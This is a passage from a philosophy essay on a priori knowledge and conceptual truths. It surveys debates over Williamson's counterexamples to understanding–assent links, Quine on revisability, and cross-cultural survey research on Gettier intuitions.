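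Williamson answers that Norman's skill includes sensitivity to untypical cases. Boghossian takes this to mean roughly that if the books had been green, Norman would have imagined a green one, and if they had varied in colour, he would have come up with nothing. Boghossian sees this as reliabilism again and thinks that Williamson's Norman is no more justified than BonJour's clairvoyant Norman. Williamson presents his argument as independent of reliabilism, but an internalist has little reason to accept that a skill justifies Norman when Norman may have no reason to think he has it.

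Williamson also replies that Boghossian has no better explanation of how people know that crimson things are red. Boghossian (2020), in *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, answers that he can show an explanation fails without offering another. He adds that people hardly ever use their imagination to find out facts like the colour of *Who's Who*, so Norman's case would be unusual even if it worked. Both points are fair, but the constitutive account already had difficulty with colours, so the lack of an alternative gives Williamson's reply some weight.

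Melis and Wright question the justification for even the belief that all crimson things are red, because imagining a typical shade of crimson does not rule out other shades of crimson that are not red. They point out that Norman could use the same method to reach the false conclusion that all *red* things are crimson, by imagining a red thing and noticing that it is crimson.

Wright therefore prefers the example "All squares are diamonds". Norman has learned to recognize squares and diamonds by their looks, but has never considered how they are related. He pictures a square, mentally turns it 45 degrees so that it rests on a corner, and sees a diamond. He concludes that all squares are diamonds. This requires him to assume that the square he pictured is typical and that any square could in principle be turned in the same way, just as generalizing from one book to all of them requires him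 to assume that the publishers use the same colour for every volume. If he doubted any of these assumptions, he could not rationally draw the conclusion that depends on it. He could remove a doubt about the squares just by thinking, whereas to remove a doubt about the books he would need to call the publishers or visit a library.

Williamson could object that Norman does not need to have thought about either assumption. So Wright distinguishes between two kinds of assumption on which a piece of evidence can depend. A person needs independent support for a *lemma* before the evidence can justify her conclusion. A *prop* also has to be true, but she can rely on it without support as long as she does not doubt it. Wright admits that nobody has a general way to tell which assumptions are lemmas and which are props.

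Wright assesses Norman's assumptions by replacing the imagined objects with real ones. If Norman holds up a volume of *Who's Who*, sees that it is red, and concludes that all recent volumes are, we would want to know why he thinks it is typical. His assumption about the publishers is therefore a lemma, and he can support it only by experience. If he turns a paper square and concludes that all squares are diamonds, his assumption about squares may be a prop, which needs no support. Even if it is a lemma, he can support it by reflection, and someone who cut out dozens of squares to make sure would look foolish. Wright sees no reason why this difference should disappear when Norman imagines the objects instead of seeing them.

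This is a strong reply, and it explains why it seems silly to ask for samples of squares. But Wright says that what entitles Norman to generalize from one square is among the hardest questions about a priori knowledge, and he has not shown that understanding the word "square" is enough. Norman's confidence may come partly from a lifetime of handling objects that keep their shape when he turns them. Williamson could then be right that experience has trained Norman's judgment, even if he is wrong that the cases of the books and the squares are alike.

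### Checking a proof

In his 2024 paper, Williamson uses mathematical proof to make the same point without relying on the claim about the books. A mathematician checking a long proof she has written down has to recognize by sight that certain lines have the form of modus ponens, much as a chess grandmaster recognizes a pattern on the board. The same ability lets her know that an instance of modus ponens is written at a certain place on the page, which is an ordinary empirical fact. If she learned that she had been hallucinating half the time, she could not reply that she had a valid proof anyway. She might go through a shorter proof in her head, but Williamson thinks she would then be using the same ability on imagined formulas.

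Boghossian had already replied to an earlier version of this example. He argues that if a reader takes a step on trust, her knowledge comes from testimony and is empirical. If she does not, she has to see for herself that the step follows, and a competent logician who is justified in believing A and "if A, then B" does not need to see B on the next line. He also thinks memory can preserve the justification for an earlier step without adding to it. This seems right about single steps. It is less convincing about whether hundreds of steps fit together, because nobody can hold them all in mind, and a mathematician who checks that has to trust what she sees on the page. So Williamson's argument is much stronger for a long proof than for the very short proof that squares have four sides.

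Williamson also thinks it unlikely that we evolved a special capacity for a priori knowledge, because extra brainpower uses energy and knowing formal logic or philosophy would have done little to help our ancestors survive. He thinks we put ordinary abilities to new uses, as people did when they developed geometry from practical techniques for measuring land. Much of this is compatible with Boghossian's suggestion that natural selection favoured creatures who could tell what follows from what, since that ability is useful in everyday life.

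### Devitt and expert judgment

Michael Devitt goes further than Williamson and denies that there is any a priori knowledge. He complains that its defenders say only that it isn't empirical. In *Intuitions*, Devitt (2012) describes intuitions as empirical judgments that people make immediately, without conscious reasoning, and that draw on their theories about the world. For example, a palaeontologist sees a bit of white stone sticking out of grey rock and thinks "a pig's jawbone". She may be sure without being able to say how she knows, and we trust her because she has studied old bones for years. But examining the stone gives us better evidence than her intuition does.

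Devitt thinks that competence gives a person data but no special authority about what the data show. If we ask a touch typist which finger types *k*, he may not know until he goes through the motion and notices that it is the right middle finger. Similarly, ordinary speakers constantly produce sentences, but linguists have reflected on them more and have better theories. Devitt cites a 1973 experiment in which ordinary people disagreed with linguists about 73 of 150 sentences that the linguists had classified as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. He would trust the linguists, but their theories may have affected how the sentences sounded to them. The disagreement alone does not show whether this happened or the linguists were better judges.

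On this view, philosophers who judge that Smith doesn't know are experts on knowledge, not on the concept of knowledge. We ask experts to identify clear cases of a kind, then study what those cases have in common, and rely less on intuitions as our theory improves. This works well for fossils, because anyone who doubts a palaeontologist's judgment can test the fossil, but it is much less clear what test would show whether Smith knows. The view is also hard to accept for squares. If the belief that squares have four sides were an empirical judgment, more samples should support it better, and they don't seem to.

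### Whether philosophers appeal to intuitions at all

Some philosophers deny "centrality", the claim that philosophers appeal to intuitions as evidence. Paget-Woods (2020), in *A New Theory of Intuition*, names Williamson, Max Deutsch, Jonathan Ichikawa and Herman Cappelen as its most notable critics. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, complains that nobody has made a careful case for the claim. He argues that if someone said philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, we would want to see a study of their eating habits.

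Cappelen studied what philosophers write and argues that when they call something intuitive, they are usually hedging or saying that people believe it before theorizing. He also examined famous thought experiments and found no sign that the verdicts have a special feel, come solely from conceptual competence, or justify other claims while needing no justification themselves. If he is right, philosophers do not treat their verdicts as exempt from requests for evidence.

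Cappelen thinks the evidence often comes from things we know without having put them into words. Saul Kripke observed in *Naming and Necessity* that a man who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" may still use the name to refer to Feynman. Readers agree because they know a great deal about how people use names. If asked why, they may say that people would blame the man for saying false things about Feynman, and an opponent can dispute whether blame is a good guide to reference. According to Cappelen, our evidence against a theory of names is that the man refers to Feynman, not that we think he does.

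Deutsch takes a similar approach to Gettier in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015). He points out that Gettier argued for his verdict, on the grounds that Smith had counted the wrong man's coins. A critic may object that this persuades us only if we already find it intuitive that someone who is right in this way does not know. Deutsch answers that philosophers can give reasons for that claim too. But if Boghossian is correct that the verdict would survive the failure of every explanation, it does not depend on these arguments. Philosophers have rejected many explanations of why Smith doesn't know, and most still think that he doesn't.

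Nevin Climenhaga argues in *Intuitions Are Used as Evidence in Philosophy* (2018) that we can tell from how philosophers behave that they treat intuitions as evidence. They tend to believe what they find intuitive, and when a theory conflicts with an intuition, the theory's defenders try to explain why the intuition is misleading. There would be little point in doing so if nobody counted the intuition as evidence. Cappelen thinks explaining away intuitions is a waste of time, and that philosophers do it because they have a false picture of their own methods. But if they do it because they believe intuitions are evidence, they are treating intuitions as evidence, even if they shouldn't.

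John Bengson appeals to Kripke's remark that something's having intuitive content is "very heavy evidence in favor of anything". Cappelen replies that Kripke was discussing whether the notion of a necessary property means anything to ordinary people. On his reading, Kripke was saying only that if a notion makes sense to people before they theorize, it very probably does make sense. The surrounding sentences support this reading, but Cappelen concedes that "in favor of anything" does not fit it entirely naturally.

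If Bengson and Climenhaga are right, philosophers use intuitions as reasons for their theories. But it does not follow that these intuitions come from understanding alone. A palaeontologist's hunch about a jawbone is also evidence, and it draws on more than an understanding of the concepts involved.

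## Whether a person can understand a conceptual truth and reject it

If being disposed to accept a proposition is part of understanding it, nobody can fully understand it without being disposed to accept it. Williamson thinks that people can understand any proposition and still reject it, and he describes some who do. His examples bear on the view that a belief needs no evidence if it comes with having the relevant concepts. When two people understand a claim equally well and only one accepts it, the one who accepts it can't answer the other just by pointing out that she understands it.

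### The strong link and the weak link

Williamson begins with the sentence "every vixen is a female fox". The strong understanding–assent link is that, necessarily, whoever understands this sentence assents to it. The parallel link for thoughts is that, necessarily, whoever grasps the thought that every vixen is a female fox assents to that thought. In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, Wikforss explains that assent here means belief, not speech, since a person might believe the sentence but find it too trivial to say. The weak link is that, necessarily, whoever understands the sentence is disposed to assent to it. A person can have a disposition without acting on it, just as a fragile glass may never break.

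The lecture notes *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) set out two further possible links: that understanding a sentence guarantees knowing it, and that understanding it guarantees being justified in believing it. Knowledge requires belief, so a person who understands a sentence without assenting to it is also a counterexample to the link with knowledge. She need not be a counterexample to the link with justification, because people can have good reason to believe things they don't believe.

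If understanding a particular sentence requires accepting it, the requirement holds necessarily, so a single possible exception refutes it. Williamson can therefore use imaginary people as counterexamples. But a defender can give up one sentence and choose another that is harder to doubt, so Williamson attacks "every vixen is a vixen", which should be as hard to doubt as any.

### Peter and Stephen

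Peter is a logician and a native speaker of English. He thinks that "every F is G" is true only if there is at least one F. A conspiracy theory he found on the internet has also convinced him that there are no foxes, so he concludes that "every vixen is a vixen" is not true. His view of "every" is less strange than his view of foxes, since for centuries logicians accepted the inference from "every F is G" to "some F is G".

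Stephen's reason is vagueness. He thinks that applying a vague word to a borderline case produces a sentence that is neither true nor false. Foxes evolved gradually, so some of their female ancestors were borderline cases of foxes. For any of these animals, both parts of the conditional "if she is a vixen, then she is a vixen" lack a truth value. As Nimtz (2009) explains in *Conceptual Truth Defended*, Stephen follows the logician Kleene, whose rules give a conditional no truth value when neither of its parts has one. "Every vixen is a vixen" is true only if the conditional is true of everything, so Stephen does not accept it, though he doesn't think it is false either.

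Williamson argues that both men understand the sentence as well as anyone. They learned English in the normal way, publish on the logic of "every", and talk about foxes and everything else without confusing anybody. They intend "every" to have its ordinary meaning, though they may be wrong about what that meaning is. A person can use a word correctly while holding a false theory of it, as most people do with "the".

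Someone who shared Peter's theory of "every" would also deny that all squares have four sides if she thought that nothing, physical or otherwise, was perfectly square. She would ask for evidence that there are any squares. Yet she might teach geometry for years without a student noticing anything odd.

Nimtz replies that Peter does not mean what we mean by "every". He compares Peter with Ellen, a student of Spanish who declares that all Spanish nouns ending in *a* are feminine but correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Ellen's false theory about her own speech doesn't affect what her words mean. Peter, however, follows his theory when he speaks, even after reflection. His sentence "every F is G" is therefore true in different circumstances from ours, and Nimtz concludes that it expresses a different thought. Other people would still report him as denying that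 every vixen is a vixen, but only because English has no separate word for what he means.

If that were correct, Peter and his colleagues should be able to end their argument by noticing the ambiguity. An American who says that biscuits are a kind of bread and an English person who denies it can end theirs this way, because each will accept that the other uses the word differently. Peter will not accept this about "every". He says that his colleagues are wrong about a word they all share, and he would change his mind if they proved him wrong about English. Nimtz's reply would be convincing if a whole community spoke as Peter does, but it is less convincing for one man who is trying to use the same word as everyone else.

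### McGee and the 1980 election

The logician Vann McGee provides a real case of expert dissent. In 1985 he published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens. One of them concerns the American presidential election of 1980, in which polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. McGee's argument has two premises:

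1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

Before the 1980 US presidential election, people who had seen the polls believed that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Modus ponens takes us from these beliefs to the conclusion that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But the same people thought that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would.

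Suppose the chances of winning were 80% for Reagan, 19% for Carter and 1% for Anderson. The first premise is certain, because Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans in the race. The second has a probability of 80% + 1% = 81%, so the probability that both premises are true is also 81%. If Reagan doesn't win, the remaining probability is 20%, of which Anderson has 1%, so his chance of winning in that case is 1/20, or 5%. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't be less probable than the premises taken together, but here the premises together have a probability of 81% and the conclusion seems to have a probability of 5%.

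Some defenders of modus ponens answer that "if A, then B" means only "either A is false or B is true". The conclusion then means that Reagan or Anderson will win, which has a probability of 81%. Most philosophers think modus ponens is valid, and Williamson assumes this too, but his point does not depend on it. If McGee is right, ordinary people were correct to reject the conclusion in 1980, so understanding "if" cannot require accepting every step of this form. If McGee is wrong, he is an expert on conditionals who understands "if" and rejects a valid rule.

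In McGee's example, the first premise contains one "if" inside another. A defender of the links could say that understanding "if" requires accepting only simpler steps, such as the one about Argerich's concert. This weaker claim is sensible, because hardly anyone finds the election argument as compelling as the one about the concert. But a logician might still come to doubt the simpler steps too.

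### Dissenters who still feel the pull

Boghossian agrees that experts can reject a conceptual truth and keep the concept, but he denies that this refutes the weak link. Peacocke's condition for having the concept *and* was only that a thinker find certain steps primitively compelling, meaning compelling without being inferred from something else. Someone may find a step compelling and still reject it because of a theory. Williamson himself compares such a person to a handcuffed prisoner who is still disposed to hit out.

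This fits Peter well. He may feel inclined to accept "every vixen is a vixen" but think he feels this way only because people usually talk about things that exist. It also explains why people who reject such a claim normally give an argument. So the strong link fails, but the cases of Peter and Stephen do not show that the weak link fails.

Williamson then extends the example to the step from "A and B" to A. Suppose an expert, whom Boghossian calls Vanna, becomes convinced that this step causes problems in some remote area such as quantum mechanics. At first she is still tempted to take the step but resists. Over the years, resisting becomes second nature and she forgets her reasons. When someone tells her that Mary ate the apple and the pear, she is no longer tempted to conclude that Mary ate the apple. Williamson thinks she still understands "and". She remembers finding the step compelling,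 feels as if she has freed herself from a common fallacy, expects other people to take the step, and can explain to them why she thinks they are mistaken.

Boghossian answers that a person can stop being inclined to accept a step in two ways. She may find it implausible because of her other beliefs, or she may find it implausible even considered by itself. Only the second would refute the weak link, and he thinks that once Vanna reaches this point, we should doubt whether she still has the concept. If her old theory no longer has any effect, we should be able to describe a child who has mastered "and" but has never found the step from "A and B" to A at all plausible. Boghossian thinks nobody can. He compares this to learning to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, where we would not say that a pupil had the idea of adding two until he could get the easy cases right.

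Vanna's expertise does not rule out her having a different concept either. When Albert Einstein developed the special theory of relativity, the word "simultaneous" came to express a new concept, on which events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, not absolutely. Boghossian thinks it is no insult to Einstein to say that the concept changed.

Williamson objects that Vanna can do far more than the child. Boghossian thinks this begs the question, because we can say that Vanna expects others to accept the step, or remembers accepting it, only if we already assume that her thoughts still contain the concept *and*. But his comparison is not neutral either, because the child never learned the ordinary use of "and", whereas Vanna used it normally for decades. People do not usually lose a concept by forgetting why they changed their minds.

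### Competence, performance and a fox in New York

Another defence draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, and her performance, which is what she does with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes that she would normally recognize. Warren uses this distinction in *Defending Understanding-Assent Links* (2021), where he argues that Williamson has not ruled out the links. In Peter's case, the defence would be that his competence disposes him to accept "every vixen is a vixen" but his theory interferes.

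But Peter is not tired or distracted, and he gives the same answer every time. Wikforss calls this kind of defence ad hoc, because nothing in the example is evidence that he has the hidden disposition. The 2011 lecture notes add that a disposition below the level of conscious thought would depend on how human brains happen to process logic, so even if all humans had it, this would not show that whoever understands the sentence *must* have it. A dissenter's speech could be evidence of a hidden disposition if, like Ellen's, it conflicted with his theory when he wasn't thinking about logic. This may be true of McGee, who presumably uses modus ponens all day. Such evidence would be harder to get for Peter, since people rarely say "every F" about things they don't believe in.

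Warren also distinguishes rejecting a sentence from failing to accept it. Peter has to reject "every vixen is a vixen", since his logic makes it false if there are no vixens, but Stephen only fails to accept it. Peter would be a counterexample to the claim that understanding the sentence rules out rejecting it, but Stephen would not. Warren separates revolutionary dissenters, who want to change how we reason, from those who claim to describe how we already reason. A revolutionary who proposed a new use for "every" would not be a counterexample, because he would mean something new by it.

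Williamson complains more generally that people who believe in the links can dismiss their critics as not understanding the language. He thinks we can't foresee all our disagreements, and that a language would serve its speakers badly if it made certain doubts impossible to express. Warren rejects the charge of dogmatism. It does not seem to apply to the weak link, at least, because critics who are inclined to accept a claim but argue against it still count as understanding it.

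Besides challenging the constitutive account, expert dissent raises a problem for the basis account, on which understanding gives a person a good ground for belief. Sosa asked how the same understanding could justify one person's belief and leave an equally competent person unmoved. Boghossian answers with an example from perception. A man in New York sees a fox, but he is convinced that there are no foxes there and that the animals that look like foxes belong to a local breed of dog. His eyes give him good evidence of a fox, but his mistaken belief keeps him from using it. Boghossian thinks a misleading theory can likewise keep an expert from recognizing a justification that her understanding still provides.

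The comparison works if the expert would accept the claim once she gave up the theory, as the man would accept that he had seen a fox. If we show Peter a fox, he will accept that every vixen is a vixen, but only because he now has evidence that vixens exist. To accept it as we do, he has to give up his theory of "every". Williamson says that the later Vanna's justification is "out of reach, not just out of sight", because no series of steps that she finds convincing leads to it. Boghossian replies by repeating that she must still feel the pull, so his defence of the basis account now depends on his answer about the weak link.

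Williamson has a further objection to the basis account. Suppose people normally know that every vixen is a vixen solely on the basis of their understanding. If "their understanding" means just the fact that they understand the sentence, then Peter understands it too, yet he does not know that every vixen is a vixen. If it means whatever abilities a particular person uses to understand the sentence, these presumably include her skill in logic. But we know any truth by understanding it and using the relevant abilities, so the sentence about vixens would not be special. A defender can answer that a fairly small amount of logical skill is enough to know that every vixen is a vixen, whereas no amount would tell us that grass is green. That difference is real, but it makes the knowledge depend on logic as well as on meaning.

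### Knowing a rule without following it

Wright thinks that Boghossian conceded too much by accepting that understanding requires even a disposition to assent. He holds that grasping a concept means knowing how to use it properly. A person can show this knowledge by stating the rules or by telling correct uses from incorrect ones, without going along with the practice, just as someone can know the rules of bridge and never want to play. Wright adds that people who share a language ought to follow its rules unless they have a reason not to, and he cites McGee as someone who offers a reason.

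Wright's answer handles Vanna better than Boghossian's does. She could know that the rules for "and" allow the step from "A and B" to A and still refuse to take it, as many people refuse to draw the inferences that go with a slur. It is less clear that Wright's answer handles Peter, who thinks he is following the rule for "every" and that the rest of us have misdescribed it. Wright would have to say that Peter shows what he knows by how he speaks, not by what he says about "every". Boghossian has suggested to Wright that the basic concepts of logic may require a closer connection between understanding and practice than other concepts do. That is plausible, since a person who never reasoned with "if" or "and" would have trouble learning any rule, including the rules for those words.

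The philosopher Paolo Casalegno imagines Mary, who has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences but can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means. Boghossian replies that Mary hardly has an expert's mastery, and that it is difficult to see how anyone could show a grasp of "if" by describing what is in front of them. He also points out that the example replaces one requirement with another, because Mary must still be able to use "and" correctly in describing scenes. There may be several ways to master a concept. If Mary's way is to accept certain reports, he suggests, then what she accepts could be a priori for her even though other people master the concept differently. Whether something is a priori would then depend on the person, which is a serious drawback.

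### Weaker links

Wikforss accepts that the people in Williamson's examples understand what they reject, but she thinks understanding has something to do with belief. She points out that Williamson always supplies a story to explain the rejection. One man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and explains away the evidence by claiming that polluted local water slows development or that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen so that they can vote. With this story, we can take him to mean what he says. Wikforss thinks nobody would be inclined to call someone competent who questioned whether vixens are female foxes, gave no reason and saw no need for one. Williamson, however, holds that a speaker without any theory could count as competent if an expert with the same pattern of answers does.

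Wikforss proposes that the links between understanding a word and accepting sentences that contain it are holistic. A person's beliefs as a whole must make sense of how she uses the word, but no single sentence tests whether she understands it. Burge's example is someone who says she drinks orangutans for breakfast. If she works in a zoo and has bought a quack remedy, she may mean it literally. Without such a story, we should take her to mean orange juice. Williamson says that a shared background is useful for communication but not necessary for meaning the same thing. Wikforss replies that if it were only useful, a speaker could be unorthodox about everything and still mean what we do, which Williamson does not want to allow.

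In *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, Rattan and Wikforss also describe an intermediate position. It holds that fully understanding a concept requires accepting particular truths, but that a person can use the concept with only partial understanding. Williamson objects that McGee defers to nobody about "if". Rattan and Wikforss answer that experts can have partial understanding too, since philosophers often make progress by getting clearer about concepts they already use well. But it isn't obvious that this kind of clarity is part of understanding a word. In her own article, Wikforss doubts that anyone has explained what full understanding requires beyond meaning the right thing.

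Meaning seems to depend on holistic links, but these give little support to the claim that some beliefs need no evidence. If Vanna needs only enough of the usual beliefs about "and" to have the concept, she can have it without any particular one of them, so having it gives her no special right to any of them.

Balcerak Jackson and Balcerak Jackson (2012), in *Understanding and philosophical methodology*, defend a different connection, arguing that we can answer many philosophical questions purely on the basis of understanding. They treat understanding as a set of abilities, and a person can keep an ability while holding a false theory. Peter can tell vixens from other animals in pictures and stories as well as anyone, and if he did so without thinking about logic, he would never find a vixen that wasn't a vixen. This explains how two people can share an understanding and differ in what they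 believe. But a person also has to use her understanding to reach the answer, and she can use it badly.

### Giving up a belief or changing a concept

Most of these replies assume a difference between rejecting a claim and ceasing to have a concept the claim involves. Quine doubted that anyone could draw this distinction in a principled way. At the end of *Two Dogmas*, he says that we can hold any statement true whatever happens if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that "no statement is immune to revision". Some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine asked how this differed in principle from Johannes Kepler's replacement of Ptolemy's astronomy.

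Topey, in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, argues that Quine was making a modest point, which he shared with the physicist Pierre Duhem. An observation contradicts a hypothesis only in combination with many others, and logic does not determine which of them to give up. The stronger claim that it is always reasonable to hold on to any statement is surely wrong, and Quine himself called it a scientific error to believe in Homer's gods.

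Grice and Strawson replied to Quine that we can give up a sentence either by admitting that it is false or by changing what it means. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, we would stop accepting "all bachelors are unmarried", but we would not have discovered a married bachelor. This is true, but Quine can ask how to tell the two cases apart.

David Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, offers a test for whether someone has changed a concept. Fred says that all bachelors are untidy, then meets a tidy unmarried man of 25 and says that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. The test is what Fred would have said earlier if someone had described such a man to him. If he would have denied that the man was a bachelor, he had an unusual concept all along. If he would have called him a bachelor, his concept has changed.

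Chalmers states the test in terms of probability. Suppose a fully rational person learns E and nothing else relevant. Her new confidence in a sentence S should equal P(S|E), the probability she earlier gave S on the supposition that E is true. If it doesn't, the meaning of S must have changed.

Chalmers's handout *Constructing the World, Chapter 7* applies this to an example from Hilary Putnam. Let S be "all cats are animals", and let E be evidence that the furry creatures in our homes are robots controlled from Mars. Imagine two women, Ada and Bea, who both give E a probability of 0.001 and are certain of S if E is false. For Ada, P(S|E) = 0.95. She thinks that if the creatures are robots, they aren't cats. For Bea, P(S|E) = 0.05, because she thinks that in that case cats are robots. Before any evidence comes in, Ada's confidence in S is

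0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.99995,

and Bea's is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.99905. Both would say without hesitation that all cats are animals.

Now they learn E, and each ends up with a confidence of 0.05 in S. Bea has rightly changed her mind about cats, and nothing suggests that she has changed her concept. But S was never analytic for her in the strong sense, since there was always possible evidence that would lead her to reject it. Ada should still have a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.05, and should say that there are fewer cats than she thought. If she has learned nothing else and made no mistake, she must now be using "cat" for the creatures in our homes, whatever they are. Two people can therefore give up the same sentence on the same evidence even though only one of them has changed what she means by it.

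If Quine is right that we can revise any statement without changing its meaning, then for every statement S there must be some possible evidence E that makes P(S|E) low. Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this. For "all squares have four sides", the only plausible candidate for E is testimony, for example if every mathematician in the world announced that the claim was false. Chalmers points out that a person might rationally give up almost any claim on such grounds, and that this doesn't show the claim was not a priori.

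Topey objects that a change of meaning can be reasonable or unreasonable. Fred would be making some sort of mistake if he saved "all bachelors are untidy" by deciding that it meant that 1 + 1 = 2. Topey therefore argues that when a rational person supposes that E is true, she should take into account how it would then be reasonable to use her words. If learning E would make it reasonable for Ada to change her use of "cat", P(S|E) should already have been low for her. Rational changes of meaning would then never break the rule, and Quine's followers could accept the rule without accepting that sentences have meanings.

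Chalmers could reply that to suppose something is not to start speaking as we would if it were true. If we called a dog's tail a leg, the dog would still have four legs. But this reply assumes that Ada can hold the present meaning of "cat" fixed while she considers E. Quine's followers doubt that she can, so the test probably won't convince them. It is still useful to someone who accepts that words have meanings and wants to know whether a word's meaning has changed, but it can miss a change. Topey notes that if "equilateral" came to mean "equiangular", we would be certain both before and after the change that all equilateral triangles are equiangular.

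The test is also much less useful for Peter, Stephen and McGee, with whom this dispute began. They gave up logical principles at least partly because of arguments. In the standard model, a fully rational thinker always gives every truth of logic a probability of 1, so anyone who comes to doubt one counts as irrational or as having changed a concept. Stephen would answer that the model assumes the logic he is questioning.

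### What would settle the dispute

Boghossian and Williamson agree that experts can reject conceptual truths they understand. They disagree about whether someone who lost all inclination to accept such a truth could still have the relevant concept. To settle that, we need a test for having the concept that doesn't depend only on whether the person accepts the disputed claim.

We could watch how Vanna uses "and" when nobody is discussing logic. Suppose a pharmacist tells her to take a white pill and a blue pill, and her husband asks whether she has to take a white one. If she says yes, she is still willing to infer A from "A and B", whatever she says in seminars, so she is not the counterexample Williamson needs. If she says that nothing follows about the white pill, and says the same about recipes, addresses and promises, it is hard to see how she still has the concept. Williamson needs a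 case between these two, in which she has no inclination to make the inference but still uses the word as we do. Such a case seems barely possible for "and", because so much of what we do with the word depends on that inference.

With other words, there is more room to reject a claim and keep the concept. Peter can speak exactly as we do about everything he believes exists, and a philosopher who denies that knowledge requires belief can go on saying who knows what, with only a few unusual verdicts. If either of them lost the inclination to accept the claim he rejects, his ordinary use of the word would hardly change, and we would have little reason to say he had lost the concept. The weak link is therefore most plausible for a few basic steps in logic, and anyone who uses it to defend a claim about knowledge will need to show that the claim is like those steps.

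## Whether an intuition can be shown to come from understanding alone

To show that the verdict on Smith is like the step from "A and B" to A, a philosopher has to establish that people reach it just by understanding what knowledge is. Introspection is an unreliable way to tell where a verdict comes from, so since about 2000 some philosophers have surveyed large numbers of people instead. If the verdict depends on the concept alone, people who share the concept should tend to share the verdict, whatever their culture, income or education.

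### Bob, Jill and the Buick

In the best-known survey, reported in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave students at Rutgers University a story like Gettier's. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

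Of 66 Western students, 17 (26%) said that Bob knows, compared with 13 of 23 East Asian students (57%) and 14 of 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (61%). In another story, scientific evidence convinces a man that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer. He doesn't know whether tobacco companies faked the evidence, though in fact they didn't. Of the adults who had never attended college, 12 of 24 said that he knows nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer, compared with 6 of the 35 who had. Weinberg and colleagues were attacking methods that derive norms for forming beliefs from intuitions about cases. They argued that if intuitions differ between groups, these methods will give the groups different norms, and they thought it preposterous that rich and poor people should have different norms.

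These samples were small, and the paper's statistics make some differences look firmer than they were. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups don't really differ. The paper instead gives the probability of getting exactly the observed counts, which is smaller. For the difference between Western and East Asian students on the car story, the standard calculation gives about 0.01 instead of 0.006, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But in a story about a man who sees a zebra at the zoo and couldn't have told it from a cleverly painted mule, 19 of 62 Western students and 12 of 24 Indian students said that he knows it is a zebra. The paper gives 0.0499 for this difference, while the standard calculation gives about 0.13, which is above the threshold.

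### What later surveys found

Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the survey about Bob and did not find the original difference, as they reported in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition*. *Western Skeptic vs Indian Realist* notes that researchers also failed to confirm most of the other findings. The difference over the zebra story, which had the weakest statistical support in 2001, did reappear in a new test described in the same paper. Among 211 Westerners and 204 Indians, the Indians were again more likely to say that the man knows.

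Stich joined the larger studies that followed. Machery, Stich, Rose and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, gave two Gettier stories to people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. People in all four countries tended to deny that the character in the story had knowledge. The Indian Philosophy Blog's *"Gettier" Intuition Across Cultures* (2015) gives the total number of participants as 521. Because all four countries are large industrial societies, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery and colleagues, 2017) extended the survey to 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, summarize the findings as showing only negligible variation between demographic groups.

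People respond much more strongly to some Gettier stories than to others. A later project tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief as in a Gettier-type case, but the difference varied by story and was smallest for one that involved a counterfeit. Responses also depend on whether a character's evidence is genuine or only apparent. Bob's evidence about the Buick was genuine when he got it. Someone who sees plastic apples in a bowl and concludes that there is fruit in the kitchen has only apparent evidence, even if there happen to be real apples in the cupboard. People are less likely to attribute knowledge when the evidence is only apparent, but Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, found that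 the pattern differed slightly between the United States and India.

Agreement about Gettier cases does not extend to every topic. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, published in Daily Nous, Machery and Stich dispute the philosopher Joshua Knobe's view that intuitions are mostly stable across groups. They argue that he relied on a selective sample and that the research as a whole shows significant variation.

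*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a survey of 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages, that tested whether people demand more evidence for knowledge when more depends on being right. The stakes made no detectable difference when the researchers described someone with a fixed amount of evidence and asked whether she knew, but they did make a difference when the researchers asked how much evidence she would need to collect before she knew. The paper concludes that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge differ from their practice. If so, a philosopher who says that verdicts come from competence has to decide whether she means the beliefs or the practice. In most surveys of Gettier stories, researchers ask only whether the character knows.

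Even perfect agreement would not show where a verdict comes from. Nearly everyone who understands "There have been black dogs" accepts it, but because they have seen or heard of black dogs. People might likewise agree about Bob because people everywhere have dealt with informants who turned out to be right by luck. Disagreement would not settle the matter either, since people can make mistakes with a concept they share.

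### The order of the questions, and whether philosophers do better

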